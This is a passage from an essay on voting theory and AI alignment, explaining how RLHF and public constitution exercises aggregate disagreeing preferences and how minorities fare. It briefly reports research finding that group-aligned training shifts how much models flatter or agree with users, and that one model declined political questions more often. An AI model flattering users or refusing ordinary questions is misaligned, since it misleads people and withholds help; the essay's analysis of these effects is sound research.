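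Majority rule is also much better than lottery voting at answering questions of fact, such as whether a bridge is safe. If Goodin and List's independent voters are each right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote among 101 of them would be right about 98 percent of the time, while a ballot drawn at random would be right only 60 percent of the time. Saunders intends lottery voting for conflicts of interest, not factual disputes, but many political questions are partly factual, and it would be rash to settle the factual part by lot.

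Anyone can recount the ballots in a majority vote, but people who lose a lottery may suspect that someone interfered with the draw. Saunders concedes that majority rule has an advantage here, although dictators have often rigged ordinary elections. Majority rule also doesn't require a seating plan or a record of past wins. When there are two options, it gives people no reason to vote against their own wishes, and repeating the vote won't change the result unless somebody has changed their mind.

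These are good reasons, but they concern results and practicality, and their weight depends on the group. A committee checking a bridge has good reason to count all the votes. The town's dispute is about what is worth paying for, and the division never changes, so the economizers' main arguments are the 50 additional satisfied wishes and an easily checked result. They would have to persuade the aesthetes that these advantages justify a rule under which the aesthetes never win.

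## Majority preferences in the training of AI models

Developers of AI models also have to combine the judgements of people who disagree. In *preference learning*, annotators compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers of the kind the annotators prefer. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that RLHF treats conflicting choices as errors about a shared truth. This is reasonable for arithmetic. Although nobody designed RLHF as a voting rule, it works as one when annotators disagree because they care about different things.

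### From comparisons to answers

Suppose the town's 100 residents are the annotators. The council asks a chatbot what to do with some spare money, and the chatbot can recommend either saving it or planting lime trees. The 75 economizers prefer the first answer and the 25 aesthetes prefer the second.

Developers first fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r. The Bradley–Terry formula connects the scores with people's choices:

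P(saving preferred to trees) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(saving) − r(trees)))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a larger gap predicts a larger majority. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that, for a single pair, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the logarithm of the ratio of votes. For a 75 to 25 split, the gap is ln(75/25) = ln 3, or about 1.1. Putting this back into the formula gives 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75 percent.

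So the reward model preserves the size of the majority. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers discard this information before fitting the model, by replacing the annotators' choices on each pair with the majority's choice. This removes the 25 aesthetes' choices from the data.

The second step trains the language model to give answers with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. It maximizes

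average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β is the weight of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. With two answers, this means that

new odds = starting odds × (votes for saving / votes for trees)^(1/β)

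If both answers start equally likely and β is 1, the new odds are 3 to 1, so the model recommends saving 75 percent of the time, as lottery voting would. If β is 0.1, the odds are 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1, and the model recommends saving more than 99.99 percent of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this relationship and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

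With a penalty weight of 0.1, a majority of 51 to 49 would get its answer only 60 percent of the time, so this isn't quite majority rule. With a weight of 0.01, it would get its answer 98 percent of the time. The penalty weight therefore determines where the result falls between lottery voting and majority rule, as the number of ballots drawn did for the town clerk. These figures assume that training reaches the best solution, but developers may stop earlier in practice.

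### The starting model as a status quo

Now suppose the starting model recommends trees 90 percent of the time. With β at 1, the odds that the trained model recommends saving are 1/9 × 3, or 1 to 3, so the 75 economizers get their answer only a quarter of the time. If all 100 annotators switched sides, formal neutrality would require the model to recommend saving three quarters of the time, but the odds would fall to 1 to 27, and it would recommend saving less than 4 percent of the time.

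The starting model thus has the same role as the status quo under a supermajority rule. Saving needs at least 91 votes out of 100 to become the more likely recommendation when β is 1, and at least 56 when β is 0.1. Lowering β makes the rule more neutral between the two answers, but it also makes the model less likely to give the minority's answer.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, identified this bias and found that it can be large. They generated pairs of answers with two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and the starting model usually gave one answer in a pair nearly all the probability. Differences in length may be one reason, since an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its *tokens* (words and pieces of words). If one answer has ten extra tokens, each with a one-in-three chance, it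 starts out 59,049 times less likely, which would exactly cancel a vote of 75 to 25 for that answer at a weight of 0.1.

This comparison exaggerates the problem for advice to a council. A model can recommend lime trees in thousands of ways, and the council cares about their combined probability, not the probability of one wording. The combined probabilities of different recommendations may still be unequal, because the starting model learned from whatever text its developers collected.

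Removing the starting model from the penalty can also lead the trained model to produce gibberish. Almost every possible string of tokens is gibberish, and the penalty had discouraged the model from producing it. When Xiao and colleagues removed the starting model from the penalty for OPT-1.3B, the trained model's *perplexity*, roughly the number of tokens it was choosing between at each step, was about 2,344, compared with 7 under standard training. Their final method ignores the starting model's preferences among answers it considers plausible and uses them only against the rest. This reduced the mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

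There is good reason for a rule used in training AI models to favor sentences over gibberish, just as there is good reason for juries to presume innocence. That reason doesn't justify a bias between saving money and planting trees.

### What researchers have proved

A recent result gives a more favourable picture of how RLHF treats minorities. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that each person values an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They show that if a model chooses between two answers with the probabilities its fitted rewards predict, its average effect on each person's welfare is the same as if it had drawn an annotator at random for each question and copied that person's choice. This is lottery voting if annotators always choose the answer they prefer and each is equally likely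 to be drawn on every question.

The result applies when β is 1 and the answers start equally likely, so it describes what the reward model has learned better than a chatbot trained at the usual values of β. The result also doesn't guarantee anonymity, because someone who labels twice as many comparisons is twice as likely to be drawn. Users who are not annotators have no vote, like the Muslims in Switzerland who could not vote on minarets.

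With more than two answers, Bradley–Terry rewards are linked to the Borda count, which ranks answers by how often they win against a randomly chosen rival. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the two rankings agree if each answer can have any score. The best fit makes each answer's predicted average win rate equal its actual one. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, ranking answers by reward also ranks them by actual win rate.

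Suppose 55 annotators rank three answers in the order B, R, G, from best to worst, and 45 rank them R, G, B. B beats each of the other answers by 55 to 45, so its average win rate is 55 percent. R wins 45 percent of comparisons with B and all of those with G, so its average is 72.5 percent. R therefore has the highest reward, although a majority prefers B to each of the others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar outcome, in which language models trained with RLHF returned R when the majority preferred B.

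The Borda result concerns neutrality across pairs. Renaming the answers would make no difference, but a majority of 55 to 45 wins when B and R are the only answers and loses when G is added. Whoever supplies the answers for comparison therefore has some of the power of the council chair who ordered the votes. In training, a language model usually supplies them, and it often produces many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that near-copies can change the rewards, and a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others. Someone has to choose the measure of similarity that the correction uses.

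Halpern and colleagues also say that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those with a narrow majority. This helped the 45 supporters of R, but it would not help the aesthetes. Suppose the chatbot could also give a balanced answer that sets out the cases for saving and for trees, and that everyone ranks this answer second. Because the economizers prefer saving, it beats the balanced answer by 75 to 25, and both beat planting trees by the same margin. Saving therefore still gets the highest reward, however often each answer appears in the comparisons.

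A real reward model cannot store a separate score for every answer, so it has to calculate scores from an answer's features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied models in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. They proved that fitting one with the Bradley–Terry formula, or with many similar methods, can violate two conditions:

- *Pareto optimality*: the rewards obey the Pareto principle, so a unanimous preference always prevails.
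- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the model can represent a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, it adopts that ranking.

Both failures are possible because the same weights must fit every comparison, so the weights that fit best overall may misrank two options that everyone ranks the same way. Ge and colleagues designed a different rule that meets both conditions. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy later showed that the Pareto failure can also occur with more complex reward models. These theorems show that the failures can happen, but not how often they do.

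Neither condition is a form of neutrality. If every annotator reversed every preference, the fitted weights would change sign and the whole ranking would reverse. But scoring answers by their features can put some at a disadvantage. Suppose length is the only feature, and the answers are 100, 200 and 300 words long. The reward can only rise or fall with length, so the middle answer can never come first, even if everyone likes it best. This is an extreme case, but reward models have to use the content of answers to score ones that nobody has compared, and neutrality across pairs would rule this out.

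An and colleagues propose a method of fitting rewards that approximates the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. They prove that the method is neutral, meaning that it treats all answers alike, and that it also treats all annotators alike. The proof covers only the fitting of rewards, so the starting model could still introduce a bias in the second step.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) instead measures how much welfare is lost. It defines a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare the method achieves. Suppose saving is worth 0.1 to each of the 75 economizers and trees are worth 1 to each of the 25 aesthetes. Recommending saving then produces a total welfare of 7.5, while recommending trees produces 25, so a model that always recommends saving achieves less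 than a third of the possible welfare.

Comparisons provide some information about how strongly people feel if those who barely care choose almost at random. The more consistently people choose, the less information their choices provide about this. If people facing the largest possible difference in value choose the better answer 99.3 percent of the time, Gölz and colleagues' formula implies that no method with one comparison per person can guarantee more than about 39 percent of the best possible average value when there are many possible answers. RLHF has a worse guarantee. If its starting model rarely produces the answers that annotators compared most often, RLHF may have to choose between answers whose rewards fit the data badly, and the loss can grow exponentially as people become more consistent.

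A method could treat every answer alike and still lose most of the available welfare because it doesn't measure who cares most, so distortion isn't a failure of neutrality either. Sen criticized voting for the same omission.

### What the alternatives give a minority

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximizing average welfare subject to harm limits, which set a minimum welfare for each person. This gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. They tested the limits on the choices of 2,387 annotators who had compared chatbot answers. Under RLHF, some annotators were worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The limits prevented this but lowered average welfare, mostly because a few annotators had preferences that were hard to satisfy without making others worse off.

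A rule that nobody may do worse than under random choice would force a coin toss between saving and trees if it applied to that question alone. The rule applies to each person's total welfare across all questions, so a model could let the aesthetes win the questions they care about most and the economizers win the others, as with storable votes. The developer would need to know each person's preferences, but the test described them with only 15 features.

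An older proposal, *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), maximizes the satisfaction of the worst-off group. It includes an impossibility result for using a single reward when preferences are diverse, and tests on the language models GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B. In the town, if winning matters equally to everyone and there is no penalty, it would recommend trees half the time, even if there were only one aesthete. This is generous to small groups, but its recommendations depend heavily on who counts as a group.

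*Nash learning from human feedback* drops the reward model. It looks for a set of probabilities over answers that no other set would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons, which social choice theorists call a *maximal lottery*. When the councillors' preferences for a garden, a playground and a car park form a cycle, the maximal lottery gives each a one-third chance, so the chair no longer decides the result. The method also has the lowest distortion that Gölz and colleagues' bound allows. But an answer that beats all the others gets all the probability. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that, with only two answers and no penalty, even the smallest majority therefore gives its preferred answer all the probability.

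Kim and colleagues want each answer's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise comparisons don't always reveal that share. For example, every pair is tied if half the annotators rank three answers x, y, z and half rank them z, y, x, but also if half rank them y, x, z and half z, x, y. Nobody puts y first in the first case, while half the annotators do in the second. Their method calculates which shares are consistent with the data and guarantees each group at least some fraction of its share. It also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

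Slocum and colleagues get a similar result by splitting the penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the model near its starting point. At the right setting, the model's answers match the annotators' shares, apart from any bias in the starting model. In tests on the language model Mistral-7B, a compromise between this setting and standard training gave the best results, because quality fell when training put too much weight on variety. The researchers suggest that some of the disagreement in the data is error, in which case favouring the majority helps to correct it. Annotators disagreed 37 percent of the time in the dataset they used. A developer who can't tell mistakes from differences in values doesn't know how much of that disagreement to preserve.

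For the vote of 75 to 25, with equal starting probabilities, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | How often the model recommends trees |
|---|---|
| Standard training, β = 0.1 | About once in 59,000 answers |
| Standard training, β = 1 | 25 percent |
| Nash learning, no penalty | Never |
| MaxMin-RLHF, no penalty | 50 percent |
| Population-proportional alignment (Kim and colleagues) | 25 percent |

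None of these methods makes the model substantively neutral. A model that recommends trees a quarter of the time still takes a side in every answer, and views with more supporters get more of the recommendations. MaxMin-RLHF comes closer to Patten's equal treatment, but only between the groups it recognizes. The balanced answer has a better claim to neutrality than any lottery between one-sided answers, but the economizers would vote it down. A developer could require balanced answers regardless of what the annotators prefer. Like the constitutional ban on established churches, this would give up formal neutrality for the sake of substantive neutrality.

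### Giving people different answers

A chatbot can also avoid the collective decision by personalizing its answers, recommending saving to the economizers and trees to the aesthetes. According to *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), one common technique is to include the user's preferences in the prompt. Other methods learn a few shared reward components and combine them differently for each user.

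*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which half the users value only the first of two answers and half value only the second. Any model that chooses between the answers with the same probabilities for everyone satisfies users half the time on average, whereas one given each user's type can always satisfy them.

Brodkey and colleagues developed a training method for groups that may overlap, and tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. Each person contributed one simulated comparison, and the researchers measured the result on ratings held back from training. For the worst-served group, the best single policy would have given 28 percent more welfare than Nash learning did, but only 8 percent more than the new method did. But the researchers also prove that the worst-case guarantee cannot improve if group membership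 reveals nothing about preferences.

This resembles Patten's field, which softball and cricket players have the same right to book. Small groups are again at a disadvantage, because they supply less data. Under Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee, reaching the same accuracy for a group one tenth the size takes about ten times as many annotators overall.

A minority's preferences may also be filtered through the majority's. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes training separate reward models for minority groups. The method removes comparisons on which the group agrees with a global reward model, and gives less weight to those where the disagreement is very large, to limit bias. This could remove errors and objectionable views, but it also makes how much each of a minority's differences counts depend on a model of everyone's preferences.

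Personalization can change more than developers intend. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) found that training a model to match a group's opinions also changed how much it flattered or agreed with users on unrelated questions, and that these changes differed between groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models given only a user's demographic group may rely on stereotypes. If a personalized model gives an aesthete only the arguments for trees, the aesthete may also never learn what trees cost.

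*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls aggregation a temporary solution, but accepts that personalized systems must be "bounded enough to preserve universal standards." People disagree about those standards too, so a developer or the participants in a public consultation have to set them for everyone.

Some decisions also affect people other than the person asking. Wojtowicz and colleagues' other data include choices about which patients should receive kidneys and where a charity should send food. If two patients need the same kidney, a model can't give both the allocation they prefer. Similarly, a chatbot can give each of the town's residents the advice they would like about its spare money, but the council can spend that money only once.

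## Public votes on how AI models should behave

However much a chatbot adapts to its users, its developer has to choose how it behaves by default and what it must never do. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand members of the public for help with these rules. Anthropic used a formula to turn people's votes into rules, while OpenAI treated people's answers as advice.

### Collective Constitutional AI

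In *constitutional AI*, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and have a model judge which of two answers fits a principle better. They use these judgements instead of human annotators' choices for preference learning. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited American adults to help write a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

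The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organizers supplied the first 21 statements. They removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries, which left 275 statements. Polis sorted the voters by their opinions into two groups, of 708 and 386 people, and the organizers kept the statements with the most support across both groups. They merged statements that repeated an idea, since repetition would have given it extra weight in training, and reworded the rest as instructions. The final constitution had 75 principles.

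Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by the public and one by the company. The two documents shared about half of their ideas. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It also told a user plainly that the moon landing was not faked, while the other model declined to give a view. But on political questions, the public's model seems to have declined to answer more often, so its answers matched the opinions of Americans slightly less well, whatever their politics.

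One of the public's principles is to provide "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation." The town's 75 economizers would vote down a balanced answer about lime trees. But they might well vote for balance as a general rule, because they don't know which side the chatbot would otherwise take on other subjects. A minority may therefore get more from a vote on rules than from a vote on answers, even if the same people vote.

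### Support across groups

The organizers ranked the statements by *group-aware consensus*, a score that Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, present as a protection for minority dissent. It multiplies together the share of each group that agrees:

score = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees × …

Suppose the town's 75 economizers and 25 aesthetes vote on two rules for the council's chatbot, and Polis has sorted them correctly.

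| The chatbot should… | Economizers who agree | Aesthetes who agree | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recommend the cheapest option | 90% | 20% | 72.5% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| state what each option costs | 70% | 65% | 68.75% | 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455 |

Recommending the cheapest option has more supporters, but stating the costs scores higher. The formula ignores group size, so an aesthete's vote has more effect on its own group, and usually on the score, than an economizer's vote does.

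Neither rule would have entered the public's constitution, which required a score of about 0.723. If support is equal in both groups, a statement needs 85 percent in each to reach that score. If one group is unanimous, the statement still needs 72.3 percent of the other. Every principle had majority support, but a majority was not enough, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to call the process a kind of majority rule. As The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains, even a small group can keep a statement's score down if its members are united against the statement.

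The organizers chose the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as Anthropic's own did, because they thought training was more likely to work if the two were similar. They did not derive it from a theory of fairness. Half of the 275 statements scored at least 0.70, which requires at least 70 percent support in both groups, so a simple majority rule would have admitted many statements that the cut-off excluded.

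The score also depends on how the software draws the groups. Polis allows two to five groups, and a statement that 80 percent of every group supports scores 0.64 with two groups but 0.33 with five.

In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) object that any single division into groups may miss important disagreements. They also found that the formula can give a statement a higher score when it loses majority support in one group. Suppose 60 of 100 people agree with a statement, and the groups have 70 and 30 members. If 60 percent of each group agrees, the score is 0.36. If 30 people from each group agree, the score rises to 0.43, although 30 is less than half of the larger group. Remesh, a similar platform, avoids this by using the lowest level of support in any group.

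One of the scores that Blair and colleagues propose needs no fixed groups. It takes every pair of people who agree with a statement and adds up how often the two vote differently on the full list of statements. In tests on real votes, it was less sensitive than the Polis score to missing votes, which are common because participants usually vote on only a fraction of the statements.

### How May's conditions apply

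May's voters compare two options, whereas people on Polis judge many statements one at a time. Agreeing with two statements doesn't show which of them a voter prefers. The software also groups people by their votes on all the statements, so a statement's score depends on how people voted on the others, which violates neutrality across pairs.

The other conditions partly hold. Anonymity holds if two people swap their entire voting records, because they also swap groups. But the score can change if an economizer and an aesthete swap votes on one statement and the groups stay the same.

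An extra vote in favour raises a statement's score as long as the groups stay the same, which is a form of positive responsiveness. But a single vote might lead the software to create an additional group, and multiplying by another fraction would usually lower the score.

The ranking is formally neutral between a statement and its opposite, but the cut-off is not. Suppose everyone agrees with exactly one of the two statements. If all the voters switched sides on everything, the same people would still agree with each other, so the groups would stay the same and the two scores would swap. But a statement with 60 percent support in both groups scores 0.36 and fails the cut-off, and after the switch it scores 0.16 and still fails. Like a supermajority rule, the cut-off favours the status quo.

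Even the neutral ranking can go against a large majority. With two groups, a statement outranks its opposite only if the percentage of the first group that agrees with it and the percentage of the second group that agrees with it add up to more than 100. If 90 percent of the economizers and none of the aesthetes agree with a statement, its opposite ranks higher, although 67.5 percent of all voters support the statement.

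### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey about the Model Spec, a document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The survey included about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings, but did not vote on the document itself.

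OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The average would be the same if everyone disagreed with the Spec on one question in five or if a fifth of the people disagreed with it every time, so it doesn't show whether there is a persistent minority.

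Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI says that changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy are less likely to succeed. The participants did not get to approve the final proposals.

May's conditions barely apply here, because no fixed rule connects the participants' rankings with the result. If everyone had ranked the answers the other way round, OpenAI could still have made the same decisions. It had a reason to keep control, because people judged each conversation in isolation and might, for example, have approved of erotica without thinking about children's safety. But a company that can reject any proposal is only consulting the public, and should not present the outcome as the public's decision. OpenAI's *Our approach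 to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback in which the company is still investing.

### Letting a model write the statements

People can vote only for statements that someone has written, and an AI model may be able to write statements that more people accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), using a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part, discussing public policy questions such as whether to lower the voting age. A developer could use the same method to draft rules for a chatbot.

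In groups of about five, participants privately wrote their opinions. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system chose the best candidates by a ranked-choice method in which near-copies of a statement don't split the vote. The participants then ranked these candidates themselves, criticized the winner, and ranked a set of revised statements.

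Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so this doesn't show that the system is better than a professional mediator. The groups also ended up less divided, as the gap between the percentages of people on each side of a question grew by about eight points on average. The gap did not change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions.

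To see how much weight minority views received, the researchers converted the opinions and group statements into numbers that represent their meaning, then measured where each statement fell between the majority's position and the minority's. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. The weight rose to 0.36 after the criticisms.

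By this measure, minorities got slightly more than a proportional share of the text. But people's own views moved more often towards the majority. The majority side grew in 29 to 32 percent of the discussions, while the minority side grew in 20 to 26 percent. Tessler and colleagues found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far its members moved, so mere exposure probably does not explain the shift.

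Including a view in the text also doesn't give its supporters a share of the decision. The whole town might endorse a statement that residents value both thrift and beauty without settling whether to plant the trees.

### What the organizers decided first

According to Baum (2020), society has no single aggregate view for an AI model to follow, because the result depends on whose views designers include (*standing*), how they identify those views (*measurement*), and how they combine them (*aggregation*). Designers have to make these decisions in advance, so on this account a developer can't avoid ethical choices by promising to do whatever society wants.

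Anthropic's exercise was open only to American adults who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. The organizers added this requirement because earlier trials without it had produced poor data. It probably excluded much of the public, since only 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023. OpenAI included more countries but required participants to read English.

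The exercises also measured different things. Nearly everyone may agree that a chatbot should be fair but disagree about which of two answers is fairer. OpenAI's method is more likely to reveal that disagreement than Anthropic's, which records the agreement.

Whoever writes the options also influences the result. Seven of Anthropic's 21 starting statements came from ideas in its own constitution, and another asked for balance on controversial political issues. Huang and colleagues think the starting list made little difference because participants added so many statements. This is plausible for Anthropic's exercise, but OpenAI's participants saw only prompts and answers that the company had selected.

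People outside the company may try to influence the result too. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) warns that anyone who can shift society's aggregate values can bias the AI systems that follow them. On Polis, campaigners could recruit people to vote alike, hoping the software would treat them as a separate group, which would let them block statements.

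Developers also decide which questions to leave out of public votes. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic announced a document that mostly explains how its Claude models should behave and why, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic did not put these rules to a public vote. They resemble the guarantee that keeps the town's chapel open. Such rules can be justified, since few people would want a survey to decide whether a chatbot should help someone make a biological weapon. But Anthropic can rewrite its constitution, whereas a constitution normally binds the government it sets up.

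### Fair treatment of claims

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that developers owe a justification to the people their systems affect. They criticize two popular goals for AI models, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". In their view, neither goal gives enough guidance when a decision involves several people with different interests, and neither adequately addresses the need to justify the system to people who disagree about values. They think the right principles are those that come from a fair process.

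An equal vote is one candidate for such a process, but fairness may require more. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* uses the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. A blind person has a stronger claim than a sighted person to a chatbot that describes pictures well, though each would have one vote. The public's constitution did include a principle about accessibility for people with disabilities. This shows that voters can respect other people's stronger claims, but the voting rule did not require them to.

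### Should a simple majority decide?

The best argument for a simple majority is that when a proposed rule fails, the matter is left to the developer or to the accidents of training, since a chatbot will behave in some way whether or not its constitution covers a subject. In Anthropic's exercise, one statement put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Both failed because they lacked support across the groups, and the organizers left trade-offs between principles to the model. A majority vote between the two priorities would have given an answer. Requiring broader agreement protects the status quo, which the company controls, even though the requirement may look cautious.

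Majority rule also doesn't need software to sort people into groups, and it prevents a small faction from blocking a rule against racist answers. The harm to minorities may often be small. Huang and colleagues found little disagreement about most statements. On their measure, the typical level of disagreement was equivalent to a vote of 87.5% to 12.5% with nobody passing.

The best argument against letting public votes decide how AI models behave is that a survey's majority has no clear right to decide for everyone else. A town's residents have some reason to accept a majority vote because they live under the same council and have to share its decisions. A survey panel's majority is a majority of the people a company invited, and a panel from other countries might have voted differently. Even in a worldwide vote, the majority would mostly be deciding how the chatbot talks to other people,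 and a religious minority could end up with a chatbot that treats their faith as a mistake in every conversation.

This objection is strongest for rules about religion and ways of life, especially where different users could have different defaults. Requiring support across groups seems worth the extra failed proposals in these cases, but only if the developer can't settle every question left open as it likes. A simple majority is easier to justify where everyone needs the same rule and the people who lose one vote can expect to win others.
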